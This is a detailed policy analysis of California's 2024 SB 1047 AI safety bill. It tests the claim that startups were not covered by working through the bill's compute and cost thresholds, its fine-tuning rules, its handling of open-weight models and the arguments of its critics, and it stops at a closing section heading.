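# California's SB 1047 and the claim that startups were not covered

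## What SB 1047 proposed and why its author said startups were exempt (September 2023 to May 2024)

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Its author, Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it on February 7, 2024 as the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act*. The Legislature passed it in late August, with "Systems" in the title changed to "Models," and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September. Much of the public argument concerned groups that Wiener said the bill did not cover, especially startups and people working on freely available models.

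The bill had no specific exemption for startups, and none of its definitions mentioned a company's age, revenue or headcount. Wiener's claim that startups were exempt was based on the size of the models they train, so whether it was true depended on how the bill measured size.

Wiener had drawn the line this way before SB 1047. In September 2023 he put out SB 294, an "intent bill", which lawmakers use to collect feedback and which cannot yet move through the legislature. The press release for it from Wiener's office (2023), *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, described requirements for companies at the frontier of the industry, triggered by the computing power behind a model. It also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and smaller developers, which SB 1047 kept.

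Three organizations outside the legislature formally backed SB 1047 as its sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, whose sister organization had published a 2023 statement comparing AI extinction risk to pandemics and nuclear war; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security California, which complained that a handful of corporations dominated the AI market. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in machine learning, endorsed the bill, as did some startup founders, including Eric Ries of the AI company Answer.AI.

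### Training compute, fine-tuning and open weights

An AI model consists largely of numbers called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model and adjusts the weights until the outputs improve. Each arithmetic operation is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number used in training is the model's training compute. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed. At that speed, roughly 10,000 of these chips would take a full year to reach the bill's compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

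In early 2024, no public model was thought to have reached the bill's compute threshold. Estimates in The Dispatch's *A New Proposed AI Regulation in California* (2024) put OpenAI's GPT-4 at about a fifth of the threshold and Google's Gemini Ultra at about half. But by Heim and Koessler's figures, training compute was growing roughly fourfold a year, so the next generation of models would probably cross it. Wiener had taken the threshold from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used it to decide which companies had to report to the federal government.

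Fine-tuning is further training that adjusts the weights of a finished model. It usually takes around 1% of the original compute, and took 14% in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of. A company can therefore adapt a model it could not afford to build. To do this on its own machines, it needs the model's weights, which developers of open-weight models publish for anyone to download, run and modify. People in the debate mostly called these models open source.

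### Who had duties

Most of the bill's duties fell on developers of "covered models", meaning models above its thresholds. Under the final text, a developer had to have cybersecurity protections, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol in place before training began. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". This meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes committed by a model with little human oversight; or other harm of comparable gravity. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. From 2026 it had to hire an independent auditor every year. It also had to send the state Attorney General an annual statement of compliance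 and report any safety incident within 72 hours. The Attorney General could sue, and the penalty for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a repeat violation. The February draft already contained versions of the shutdown, protocol, testing and enforcement provisions, but the compulsory yearly audit came later. Legislators dropped the draft's requirement that developers certify their safety findings, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division.

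Companies that trained no models could also have duties under the bill if they operated a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster as closely networked machines that could perform at least 10^20 operations per second, fast enough to complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. When a customer used enough of a cluster to train a covered model, the operator had to establish who the customer was and how it paid, ask whether it meant to train such a model, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's work. The versions before the Senate that spring also required operators to publish their prices.

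The final whistleblower rules barred a developer and its contractors and subcontractors from stopping or punishing an employee who took safety concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner. A firm of any size, even one with ten people, could have come under these rules by taking on work for a covered model's developer. The duty was light, and a well-run firm would have met it without extra effort.

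### The argument for leaving startups out

Wiener's office made the claim in its strongest form the day he introduced the bill. Its press release, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, said the bill "creates no new obligations for startups or business customers of AI products." KQED repeated the point in *California Lawmakers Take On AI Regulation With a Host of Bills*, reporting that the duties were for companies building the most powerful models, "not the wee startups".

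The reasoning was roughly that severe risks would appear first in the largest models, which only a few rich companies could train, so a rule limited to those models would protect the public and spare everyone else.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee (2024), in its analysis of the bill, printed Wiener's explanation of the link between a model's size and its danger. He wrote that a model's average performance rises predictably with training compute, although performance on any single task is harder to predict. The largest models so far had used about 10^25 operations. Tests had found no hazardous capabilities in them, but had found warning signs that much larger models might have some. He concluded that it was prudent to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations before release.

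This assumes that compute tracks risk, which is true up to a point. Heim and Koessler cite the "scaling laws", the measured pattern that more training compute lowers a model's error, which tends to make the model more capable. But they also call compute an imperfect proxy, because some huge models will be harmless, some small ones will be dangerous, and better algorithms keep lowering the compute needed for a given ability. An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued in its letter to the committee that smaller models can present much greater risks than large ones and that the threshold would be obsolete within a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) later advised against using training compute alone, partly because it doesn't measure how widely people adopt a model.

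This gives reason to doubt that one fixed compute threshold will keep separating dangerous models from safe ones, but it doesn't defeat the case for testing very large models. Heim and Koessler themselves favored compute thresholds as a first filter to choose which models to examine more closely.

The point about money also weakens over time. The committee wrote that 10^26 operations were "currently out of reach for all but a handful of entities", and Wiener's office put the price of such a training run at over $100 million. The bill's definition of a covered model didn't include a dollar figure until June, when $100 million became a legal test. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold fixed in operations covers companies with less money, which Heim and Koessler give as one reason a regulator might need to raise it.

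"Spares everyone else" is the least secure part, because it can refer to legal coverage or to indirect effects. A company is legally covered if the bill itself places a duty on it. Startups that build applications had a strong case that they were not covered in this sense. The February definition of a developer excluded any "application developer using sourced models", and the main safety duties applied only to models that were not derivatives of another model. An indirect effect is a cost or loss that reaches a company with no duty under the bill. For example, according to the committee's analysis, a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities in its model had to place "reasonable requirements" on those who built derivative models from it. A startup fine-tuning that model would have had no duty to the state, but its license terms might still have included requirements that came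 from the bill. The developer might also have decided not to release the weights, a possibility that dominated the argument over the summer.

Many early critics were worried about the bill's indirect effects. Jeremy Howard (2024), in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, called the bill's intent commendable but listed concerns about its effects on open-source developers, small businesses and innovation. His response appeared on the website of Answer.AI, whose co-founder Wiener's office had quoted in support of the bill. Assuring Howard that small businesses were not covered would have addressed only some of them.

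### The "similar performance" test

Even on legal coverage, the first draft did not do what the press release promised. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations in 2024". It also covered any model that "could reasonably be expected to have similar performance" on the benchmarks, or standard tests, commonly used to measure leading general-purpose models. Industry practice and standards bodies would decide what counted as similar. A separate paragraph added any model with "capability below the relevant threshold on a specific benchmark" but "of otherwise similar general capability".

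Dean Ball, a policy analyst, noticed the problem within days. The performance test ignored what a model had cost to make, so the bill "applies to startups as well as large corporations", as Ball wrote in *California's Effort to Strangle AI*. He pointed out that open-source developers compete on efficiency. Models that matched GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, with a small fraction of its parameters were already coming out almost weekly. He found the added paragraph baffling because the bill didn't specify what the capability had to be similar to.

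According to the Judiciary Committee, the performance test was meant to keep powerful models covered once more efficient training made 10^26 a poor guide, which people worried would happen soon. The test protected the first part of Wiener's argument but undermined the rest. If more capable models are more dangerous, and capability gets cheaper, a law that covers models based on their danger will eventually apply to companies that are not rich.

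The committee noted that "in 2024" had been left in the compute test by mistake, and Wiener agreed to remove it. The version of the Act amended on April 16, 2024 dropped the vague extra paragraph. It covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or if its training took enough operations that one could reasonably expect it to perform similarly to or better than a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The standard of comparison in that second test would stay at the 2024 level even as the field advanced.

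Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every year. A startup in 2027 could then match a 10^26 model of 2024 with about 1.25 × 10^25 operations, an eighth of the threshold. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million in 2024 and prices never fell, the startup would spend about $12.5 million, and its model would still be covered. The halving rate is hypothetical, but any steady improvement would eventually have the same effect.

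Coverage might not have burdened this startup much. The April text offered a "limited duty exemption" to a developer whose model would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that already had an exemption, and would have no greater general capability. By 2027 a company with 2024-level technology could perhaps have qualified. It would still have had new obligations to work through the applicable safety guidance and certify its conclusion under penalty of perjury, though these would have been far from ruinous.

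The April wording referred to benchmarks of general performance, so a good score on one or two of them should not have been enough for a model to be covered. Some critics read the test more broadly. The Dispatch suggested that Microsoft's small language models could be covered because they did well on particular benchmarks. It was fair, though, to ask who would choose the benchmarks. The committee asked this too, said the definition "suffers from a lack of clarity", and recorded Wiener's commitment to work on it.

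### The letter of May 20

After several weeks of argument on social media, Wiener (2024) answered the critics in *An Open Letter to the AI Community*. He wrote that "the vast majority of AI startups" would avoid the requirements because they were not training such models from scratch, and that all developers of AI applications would avoid them too. He also wrote that "no garage startups or teenagers tinkering with open model weights" would have to do anything. The shutdown duty ended once a model left its developer's possession, so publishing weights did not breach it. He added that companies of any size could already face lawsuits under ordinary California law if their models caused harm.

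"The vast majority" is a weaker and more defensible claim than "no new obligations for startups". It was probably true of the startups that existed in May 2024. But the letter described the covered models as those trained with 10^26 FLOP "or those with similar capabilities", so a startup that trained a model with such capabilities from scratch in 2027 would still be covered, even if it did so at low cost.

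Wiener conceded part of this, writing that some people had raised "good faith concerns" that the bill's current language could burden the smaller developers and academics it was supposed to protect. He was considering amendments to the definitions of covered and derivative models so that startups and academics who were not spending frontier-level sums would have "clarity that they will face no new requirements". The campaign website, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, made the weaker claim that most startups should expect "little or no new duties".

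The law firm Orrick (2024) reported that the Senate passed the bill the next day, May 21. The bill went to the Assembly with the performance test still in place, and Wiener removed the test in June. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who had supported the bill, wrote in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that the change severely weakened it.

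## The cost threshold and the dispute over who would cross it (June to August 2024)

Wiener announced at a town hall that a cost threshold would replace the performance test, shortly before the change appeared in the bill. A covered model would have to use more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million to train. He said he wanted a "light touch" law, and the news site Transformer headlined its report *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. Ari Kagan, who spoke beside him on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition was meant for "an extraordinarily small number of companies" that spent hundreds of millions of dollars on training.

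In the June 5 text, the California Legislature removed the similar-performance test and required a model to meet both remaining conditions. Its training had to take more than 10^26 operations, and that much computing had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". From 2026, the dollar figure would rise with consumer prices.

This fixed the flaw that Dean Ball had found in February. The $12.5 million startup in the earlier example, which the April text would have covered, meets neither of the June tests.

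### What 10^26 operations cost

The cost of a training run depends on how fast the chips work, how much of that speed the developer manages to use (the utilization), and the rent:

cost = operations ÷ (operations per chip-hour × utilization) × price per chip-hour

Nvidia's H100, its leading AI chip at the time, has a rated speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit number format common in training. At 40% utilization it completes about 1.42 × 10^18 operations an hour, so 10^26 operations take about 70 million chip-hours. Renting the chips at $2 an hour brings the cost to about $140 million. If the rental price falls below about $1.42 an hour, the run costs less than $100 million, and a developer can exceed 10^26 operations without being covered.

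Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had done a similar calculation in March in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024). He assumed the same utilization and rental price but an 8-bit format, which doubles the chip's speed, and got 35 million chip-hours and $69 million. For the older A100, at 60% utilization and 80 cents an hour, he got $119 million. He then multiplied the H100 figure by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster problems and "general screwups", which gave $104 million, almost exactly the figure the Legislature adopted in June.

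The rent was the least settled number. Cheah (2024), in *$2 H100s*, reported that an H100 cost $8 an hour in 2023, if one could get it, and that by October 2024 seven resale markets offered it for under $2. Providers selling contracts of three to five years had asked for $4 or more in 2023 and $2.85 or more a year later. At these prices, and 40% utilization, one flawless run of 10^26 operations would cost:

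| H100 rent per hour | 16-bit training | 8-bit training |
|---|---|---|
| $8 (2023, when available) | $562 million | $278 million |
| $4 (long contract, 2023) | $281 million | $139 million |
| $2.85 (long contract, 2024) | $200 million | $99 million |
| $2 (just above resale prices, October 2024) | $140 million | $69 million |

The two thresholds were close together in 2024, and a developer's choice of number format could decide which one mattered. With 8-bit training at $2 an hour, $100 million bought about 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and models trained with no more than that were outside the bill.

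Zvi saw this immediately and thought the compute threshold would effectively no longer matter. The old definition grew stricter over time, but the new one would grow looser, because $100 million would buy more computing every year and better methods would get more out of it. He consoled himself that the biggest models would soon cost far more than $100 million anyway.

### Disputes over the accounting

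Some opponents objected that nobody could say for certain what a training run costs. Anjney Midha, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), raised this in an interview on the firm's website, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* (2024). He asked whether the total should include data, researchers' salaries, earlier training runs and payments for human feedback. He thought startups would struggle with these questions, while large companies had "armies of lawyers" to settle them.

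The bill's text already settled most of this. It counted only the cost of computing power, not salaries or data, and valued it at market prices, so what a company had paid made little difference. A developer that owned its chips had to value their use at the going rental rate. On a plain reading, a startup training on free cloud credits had to do the same. This method tends to produce high figures. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as large, on average, as estimates that spread the hardware's purchase price over its useful life.

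Midha's question about earlier runs was better. The bill didn't say whether computing lost to crashes and false starts counted toward the total. In Clark's example, including it raises the same model's cost from $69 million to $104 million, which puts it over the threshold. The term "average market price" was also imprecise, because the same chip rented at several rates depending on the contract. But these ambiguities mattered only if training a model took more than 10^26 operations, so a startup well below that could skip the cost calculation.

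Ten policy specialists, most of them from free-market groups, took the accounting point further in a June letter. The International Center for Law & Economics' *CA SB 1047 AI bill coalition letter* (2024) predicted that the Frontier Model Division, the new state office, would have an incentive to investigate companies' finances to check that they weren't training covered models. The Division's duties in the July text didn't include inspecting anyone's finances, but it could ask the operators of large computing clusters for their customer records, so it would have had some information about who was buying computing on this scale.

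The coalition also objected that the rule penalized companies for training a model first. It argued that a company that trained a model above the threshold would be regulated "in perpetuity", while a competitor could train a comparable one six months later, at lower prices, and avoid regulation.

"In perpetuity" is an overstatement, because the developer had to certify yearly only while the model, or a version it controlled, remained in use or on offer. The rest of the coalition's example is right in principle, but six months would usually be too short for the cost to fall below the $100 million threshold. Cottier and colleagues assume that the computing a dollar buys grows by about 38% a year. At that rate, a $110 million run would cost $94 million six months later, so the competitor would not be covered, but a $150 million run would stay above the threshold for about fifteen months. H100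 rental prices fell much faster than this between 2023 and 2024, so the example was realistic at times.

This favored most startups, because they more often follow other developers than lead. The drawback for safety was that two equally dangerous models could face different rules because of when their developers trained them. Zvi disliked the amendment for much the same reason, but he wanted a stronger bill, while the coalition wanted Wiener to rewrite or withdraw it.

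### Changing the threshold after 2026

In *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection worried that the compute threshold would become too high or too low. A model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm. Or models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless, and testing them would waste the Division's time when other models were a thousand times larger. The committee's amendments, added to the bill on June 20, required the Division to update the compute thresholds by January 1, 2027 and every year after that. They left the $100 million cost threshold in the statute, so only a new law could change it.

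The same amendments removed the limited duty exemption, which the committee found confusing because developers had to claim it before the model existed. A company that crossed both thresholds with an unremarkable model therefore lost an easy exemption.

Startup founders were uneasy about the new power to change the threshold. Daniel Jeffries, who ran the startup Kentaurus AI, told Fortune that officials "could move the threshold up or down" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). In August a16z wrongly complained that the bill put "no requirements or guardrails" on the process. The July text from the California Legislature required the updated definition to reflect the scientific literature and accepted standards and to apply to the models posing the greatest risk. It also required the Division to consider how much computing had gone into models found likely to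 cause critical harm, any similar federal thresholds, and comments from industry, academics and the open-source community. These instructions are broad, though, and a determined regulator could probably have justified quite different numbers under them.

The $100 million cost test was the real limit on the regulator. When legislators dropped the Division in August and gave its power over the thresholds to the state's Government Operations Agency, Zvi worked out the consequence in *Guide to SB 1047*. He was "very confident" that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027. If so, the agency could raise the compute threshold, but lowering it would have no effect. If 10^26 operations cost $69 million, cutting the threshold to 10^25 would add no models, because a run of that size would cost about $7 million and fail the cost test. Raising it to 10^27 would exempt every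 model trained with between 1.44 × 10^26 and 10^27 operations.

This depends on the price forecast, and rental prices didn't keep falling. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* describes high prices and almost no availability in early 2026. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* shows the median price for a group of chips that includes the H100 rising from $1.35 an hour in October 2024 to $1.60 in November 2026. At $1.60, an H100 run of 10^26 operations costs about $56 million in 8-bit training and $112 million in 16-bit. The group also contains cheaper chips, so the true H100 costs are probably somewhat higher. Zvi's forecast looks safe only for developers who train in 8-bit, and doubtful otherwise.

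A weaker version of his point holds whatever happens to prices. No regulator could use this power to cover a model trained from scratch for less than $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost $140 million, for example, the agency could lower the threshold to about 7 × 10^25 and bring in runs costing between $100 million and $140 million, but lowering it further would bring in no more.

The fine-tuning threshold, by contrast, had no dollar minimum until August. *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* objected that the Division could change that threshold enough that even small teams would have to hire an auditor. This was a fair reading of the June and July texts.

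### The founders' letter and Wiener's reply

Y Combinator, which funds and trains early-stage startups, organized a letter against the bill in June, and more than 140 companies signed. According to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*, the signatories argued that AI was still evolving and that a specific metric could quickly become arbitrary. They also feared that developers would leave for other states. Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes their warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software.

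Wiener replied to Y Combinator and a16z on July 1. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024), he said the $100 million threshold meant that the bill reached "only large labs, not startups". He argued that startups therefore had no reason to fear jail or new liability, and that perjury in any case requires a knowing lie. On the question of leaving California, he said the bill would apply to any developer doing business in the state. In August a16z answered that the text contained no such condition.

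Wiener acknowledged that the founders' concern about the threshold was reasonable. Much as he had in the spring, he argued that 10^26 operations was more compute than had been used to train any model then released, and that, on the evidence then available, those models couldn't cause critical harm. He also argued that the $100 million threshold limited the bill to the largest models, and that the new power to adjust the compute threshold would allow it to be updated as the science changed.

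Nobody in the exchange named a released model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Assembly committee put the leading models at roughly a tenth of that, which was probably too low, since a16z listed three above 3 × 10^25. But the founders had asked about future models, and the safety of models below 10^26 in 2024 is weak evidence about those in 2028, when developers will know how to do more with the same computing. Wiener had answered partly by pointing to regulators' power to adjust the computing threshold, but the cost threshold largely prevented them from using it to cover smaller, cheaper models. If such models became dangerous, regulators would have to go back to the Legislature.

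### Whether startups were already spending $100 million

In a reply dated August 2, a16z disputed the claim that startups were not covered. The firm had more than $35 billion in committed capital and investments in nearly 100 AI developers, so it knew the market and had a large stake in the outcome. a16z's *Senate Bill 1047* (2024) called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and asserted that even early-stage AI startups had training costs that "routinely exceed" it. As evidence, it cited the many AI startups, including several that a16z had invested in, that had received well over $100 million from investors to pay for training.

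The amount a company has raised is a poor guide to what it spends on one training run. *Report on Frontier Model Training* estimates that GPT-4 cost about $500 million in all, but that renting the hardware for its final training run would have cost about $60 million. Cottier and colleagues similarly estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy, and that the final run used up about $40 million of that, including energy. In the four models they studied closely, research staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the development cost. They also assume that experiments and failed attempts can bring total computing to as much as four times that of the final run. A startup with $100 million in the bank was therefore unlikely to spend $100 million on computing for a single model. In March, Clark had guessed that very few American companies had spent that much, although many had spent more than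 $10 million.

The word "routinely" was therefore unsupported, but a16z was right that the bill had no exemption for startups. A two-year-old company that raised a billion dollars and spent $150 million on computing to train one model with more than 10^26 operations would have had the same duties as Google. Wiener's phrase defined such a company as a large lab. The threshold would also have applied to organizations other than businesses. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI platform Hugging Face, told Fortune that public or philanthropic organizations and coalitions of researchers might also train such models.

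The letter's forecast was less careful. In it, a16z counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, where there had been none sixteen months before. It noted that training compute was growing 4.1 times a year and concluded that the number of covered models would probably "at least triple within the year". But 3 × 10^25 was the bill's threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered. The three models a16z counted (Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Llama 3.1-405B and probably GPT-4) had been trained from scratch, where the threshold was 10^26. The bill covered none of them, so there were no covered models to triple. The 4.1 figure also describes growth in the size of training runs, not their number. At that rate, a developer at 3 × 10^25 would reach 10^26 in about ten months, so some models would have crossed the compute threshold soon.

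The firm also cited Moore's Law, the pattern of chips growing more powerful at little extra cost, and recalled the export controls of the 1990s, whose definition of a supercomputer would cover a modern phone. Midha had made the same argument in June. It is a good argument against a threshold set only in operations, but not against one that also requires $100 million of spending, because cheaper computing makes the spending condition harder to meet. Midha added that models using far fewer than 10^26 operations would soon match those that used that many, so the bill would come to cover many more models. That had been true under the bill's performance test, but Wiener had removed the test two weeks earlier.

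Engine, an advocacy group for startups, made a more measured case on August 6. Its *SB 1047* (2024) accepted that the bill would at first apply to only a handful of developers and called the amended thresholds an improvement. It argued that computing prices and inflation would not move together, and that officials might later lower the threshold to regulate more companies, "like the federal income tax over time". For models trained from scratch, only the Legislature could have lowered the threshold in any way that mattered.

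### If spending grows faster than prices fall

A better argument for a16z was that companies don't keep their budgets fixed as computing gets cheaper. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the cost of training frontier models, measured in cloud prices, had grown by a factor of 2.5 a year since 2016. That growth is much faster than the 38% yearly gain in what a dollar of computing buys, and adjusting for inflation would barely reduce it.

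Doubling their $40 million estimate for GPT-4 to approximate cloud prices gives about $80 million for a model released in March 2023. If the trend held, the most expensive run would pass $1 billion around the end of 2025. A company spending a tenth as much as the leader would then reach the $100 million threshold, and its model would very likely exceed 10^26 operations too. The bill could therefore have covered many more than the top few developers within two years of the veto, without any change to its thresholds.

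Some of those companies might have been young enough to count as startups, but none could have been small in the sense that Wiener's audience had in mind, because each would have put $100 million of computing into a single model. Zvi thought it "Obvious Nonsense" for a company spending that much to claim it was short of money. The a16z letter had already argued in a footnote that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. It is hard to believe that a written protocol and an annual audit would have put such a company out of business. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm was more serious, since a young company might have spent most of its capital on that one model.

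## Modified models, open weights and companies with no duties (June to September 2024)

A startup is much more likely to adapt a large model that another company has released than to spend $100 million training its own. Legislators therefore had to decide whether the company that trained the original model or the company that changed it should be responsible for the modified version. They rewrote the rule three times between June and August.

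### From no clear line to a $10 million minimum

Before June, the bill counted almost anything built from an existing model as a "derivative model", which was exempt from the main safety duties. A rich company could therefore download another developer's weights, train them for ten times as long as the original developer had, and have almost no duties under the bill. The original developer might have been held responsible for the result. Zvi considered this the bill's biggest problem at the time.

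Under the June 5 text, a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the compute that went into the original counted as a new model, and the original developer was no longer responsible for it. Nobody could apply this rule without knowing how much compute the original had taken, so developers who released weights also had to give fine-tuners enough information to work it out.

The amendments of June 20 replaced the percentage with a fixed number. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model, with the full set of duties. In August, legislators added a requirement that the fine-tuning also cost more than $10 million at average cloud prices.

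Suppose a company trains a covered model with 2 × 10^26 operations and releases the weights. A startup spends $2 million on fine-tuning it. At $2 per H100-hour, that buys roughly 1.4 to 2.8 × 10^24 operations, depending on the number format. A richer firm fine-tunes the same model with 4 × 10^25 operations, which costs about $28 million to $56 million.

| Test for becoming responsible | Startup spending $2 million | Firm using 4 × 10^25 operations |
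|---|---|---|
| June 5: over 25% of original compute | About 1%, so the original developer answers | 20%, so the original developer answers |
| June 20: at least 3 × 10^25 operations | Under a tenth of the threshold, so the original developer answers | Above the threshold, so the firm answers |
| August: at least 3 × 10^25 operations, costing over $10 million | Below both, so the startup has no duties | Above both, so the firm answers |

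The startup had no duties as a developer under any of these rules. At 2024 prices the $10 million condition made no difference to the richer firm either, because 3 × 10^25 operations already cost $21 million to $42 million. The condition could protect startups later, if computing became cheaper. At a tenth of the 2024 price, the same number of operations would cost about $2 million to $4 million, and under the June 20 rule a startup with that budget would have needed a safety protocol and a yearly auditor. Zvi presumed that the cost would fall below $10 million by January 2027. At the H100 rental prices of November 2026 it would still be about $17 million to $34 million, so he probably expected it to fall too fast, at least for that chip.

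The dollar minimum also addressed the earlier objection that officials could lower the fine-tuning threshold until it covered small teams. Under the August amendments, officials could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors, Nathan Calvin promised that smaller fine-tuning runs would "never produce obligations under the bill".

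Calvin described a second protection, for companies that might not know how much fine-tuning a released model had already had. The August text made clear that a company had to reach the whole threshold through its own fine-tuning. If three unconnected firms in turn each spent 2 × 10^25 operations on the same model, none of them would become its developer. Calvin expected ordinary legal standards to stop companies from splitting up a run on purpose.

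### The claim that anyone who modified a model was covered

On August 2, before these amendments, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that "anyone who has access to a covered model and modifies it" would be subject to the law. If true, this would have made his claim about startups false.

The firm was right that the bill then set no cost condition for fine-tuning and no minimum size for a "covered model derivative". Attaching a search tool to a copy of a covered model was enough to create a derivative, but creating one didn't give anyone duties. Those fell on a "developer", which since June 20 had meant a person who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one above the threshold. A startup that only attached a search tool was therefore not a developer.

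The confusion is understandable, because the word "derivative" appears throughout the duties. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added it to keep large developers from avoiding those duties. Under the earlier text, a lab could have copied its own model to different hardware, called the copy a derivative and claimed an exemption. The committee's change made developers responsible for both their covered models and the derivatives.

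The same committee deleted a list of people who were not developers, which had included "an application developer using sourced models" and end-users. The committee was concerned that a company could use the list to avoid being classed as a developer, for instance by buying a computing cluster, training a model on it and claiming the exclusion for clusters. The replacement definition was narrower, and small modifiers didn't need an exemption from it, though a startup founder comparing the two versions might have thought that one had disappeared.

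So a16z was wrong about which companies the bill legally covered, even under the version it was reading. A startup that worked for a developer could still have had a contractor's light whistleblower duties. The August amendments made those duties lighter by letting contractors use the developer's internal reporting process instead of setting up their own.

The letter's warning that startups might suddenly lose access to a model if the Attorney General got a court to shut it down was better founded, because this could happen even to a startup with no duties under the bill. The August amendments removed the explicit references to shutdown and deletion as remedies, but courts could still issue injunctions.

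### Why a developer might keep its weights private

The most serious form of this worry was that companies would stop releasing weights at all. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents feared companies like Meta would close their models to reduce liability, leaving startups that couldn't afford to train their own "with nothing".

Someone had to be responsible for small modifications to a covered model, so if the modifier wasn't, the original developer was. The developer's duties to safeguard the model before release, and to withhold it if the risk was unreasonable, also applied to its derivatives, including those outside the developer's control.

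The Assembly committee supported the bill but had its own doubts about this. It wrote that the June 20 rule required the original developer to guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning with up to nearly a third of the original compute, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." It cited OpenAI's guidance that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). According to leaked figures, GPT-4's original training used 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many.

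Changing a model's behavior doesn't necessarily make it dangerous, and the committee admitted that the leaked figures might be unreliable. But even if the figures were far off, the amount of fine-tuning that can alter a model would still be much smaller than the amount that made somebody else responsible for it.

The committee's solution was to let regulators adjust the threshold as evidence came in. But lowering it would have helped original developers by moving duties onto smaller fine-tuners, many of them startups. The $10 million minimum, the amendment that best protected startups from duties, settled this conflict in favor of the fine-tuners. It made Wiener's claim about legal coverage much more secure, but supporters read it as leaving the original developer permanently responsible for every cheaper modification.

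The final text from the California Legislature also voided any contract term that shifted liability under the bill to someone in exchange for access to a developer's products. This kept a lab from using its license to make a startup pay for the lab's violations. It also removed one protection that might have made a nervous lab comfortable releasing weights.

### What the critics predicted

Several critics made this argument within a few days in early August. Engine said startups cared because open models save them the expensive parts of development and let them concentrate on their own product, often through fine-tuning. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that smaller companies have advanced models because bigger companies make them available. She argued that if the original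 developer were liable for someone else's misuse, its "natural response" would be to stop making its models available. She allowed that the risks of open models might justify such a precaution, but thought current evidence suggested otherwise. She cited a July report in which a federal agency advised against restricting open weights for now.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), three organizations that build or distribute open software and models, compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker can't promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They objected in particular to the requirement to identify tests that would give "reasonable assurance" about derivatives.

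The comparison is a bit unfair to the bill, which concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters, because a word processor adds very little to anyone's ability to cause those. But the point about control is right. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and cut off a user. It can do neither once it has published the weights, so an open-weight developer would find the same duty harder to meet.

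The best-known academic critic was Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford. In an August essay for Fortune, Li (2024) argued that developers, "particularly budding coders and entrepreneurs", can't predict every use of their models, and that the bill would make them "pull back and act defensively". Gary Marcus replied in *Dear Fei-Fei* that the bill didn't require them to predict every use, only to take reasonable safeguards against a short list of severe harms. He could have added that budding coders weren't developers under the bill. Li's prediction makes more sense for Meta than for the people she named, although they might have lost access to Meta's next model.

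Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and the founder of DeepLearning.AI, predicted in *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk* that some developers would "simply refrain from releasing cutting-edge AI products". He wrote before the August amendments, when a false certification could still lead to a perjury charge. To show that compliance was impossible, he quoted the duty to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications" of a model and all its derivatives. In both the June and the final texts, that duty covers only derivatives "controlled by the developer", a limit his quotation replaces with an ellipsis. The duty therefore doesn't cover copies that strangers have downloaded and changed. The rules on release did cover those copies, so Ng could have made a stronger argument by citing them.

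### The replies from Wiener and his supporters

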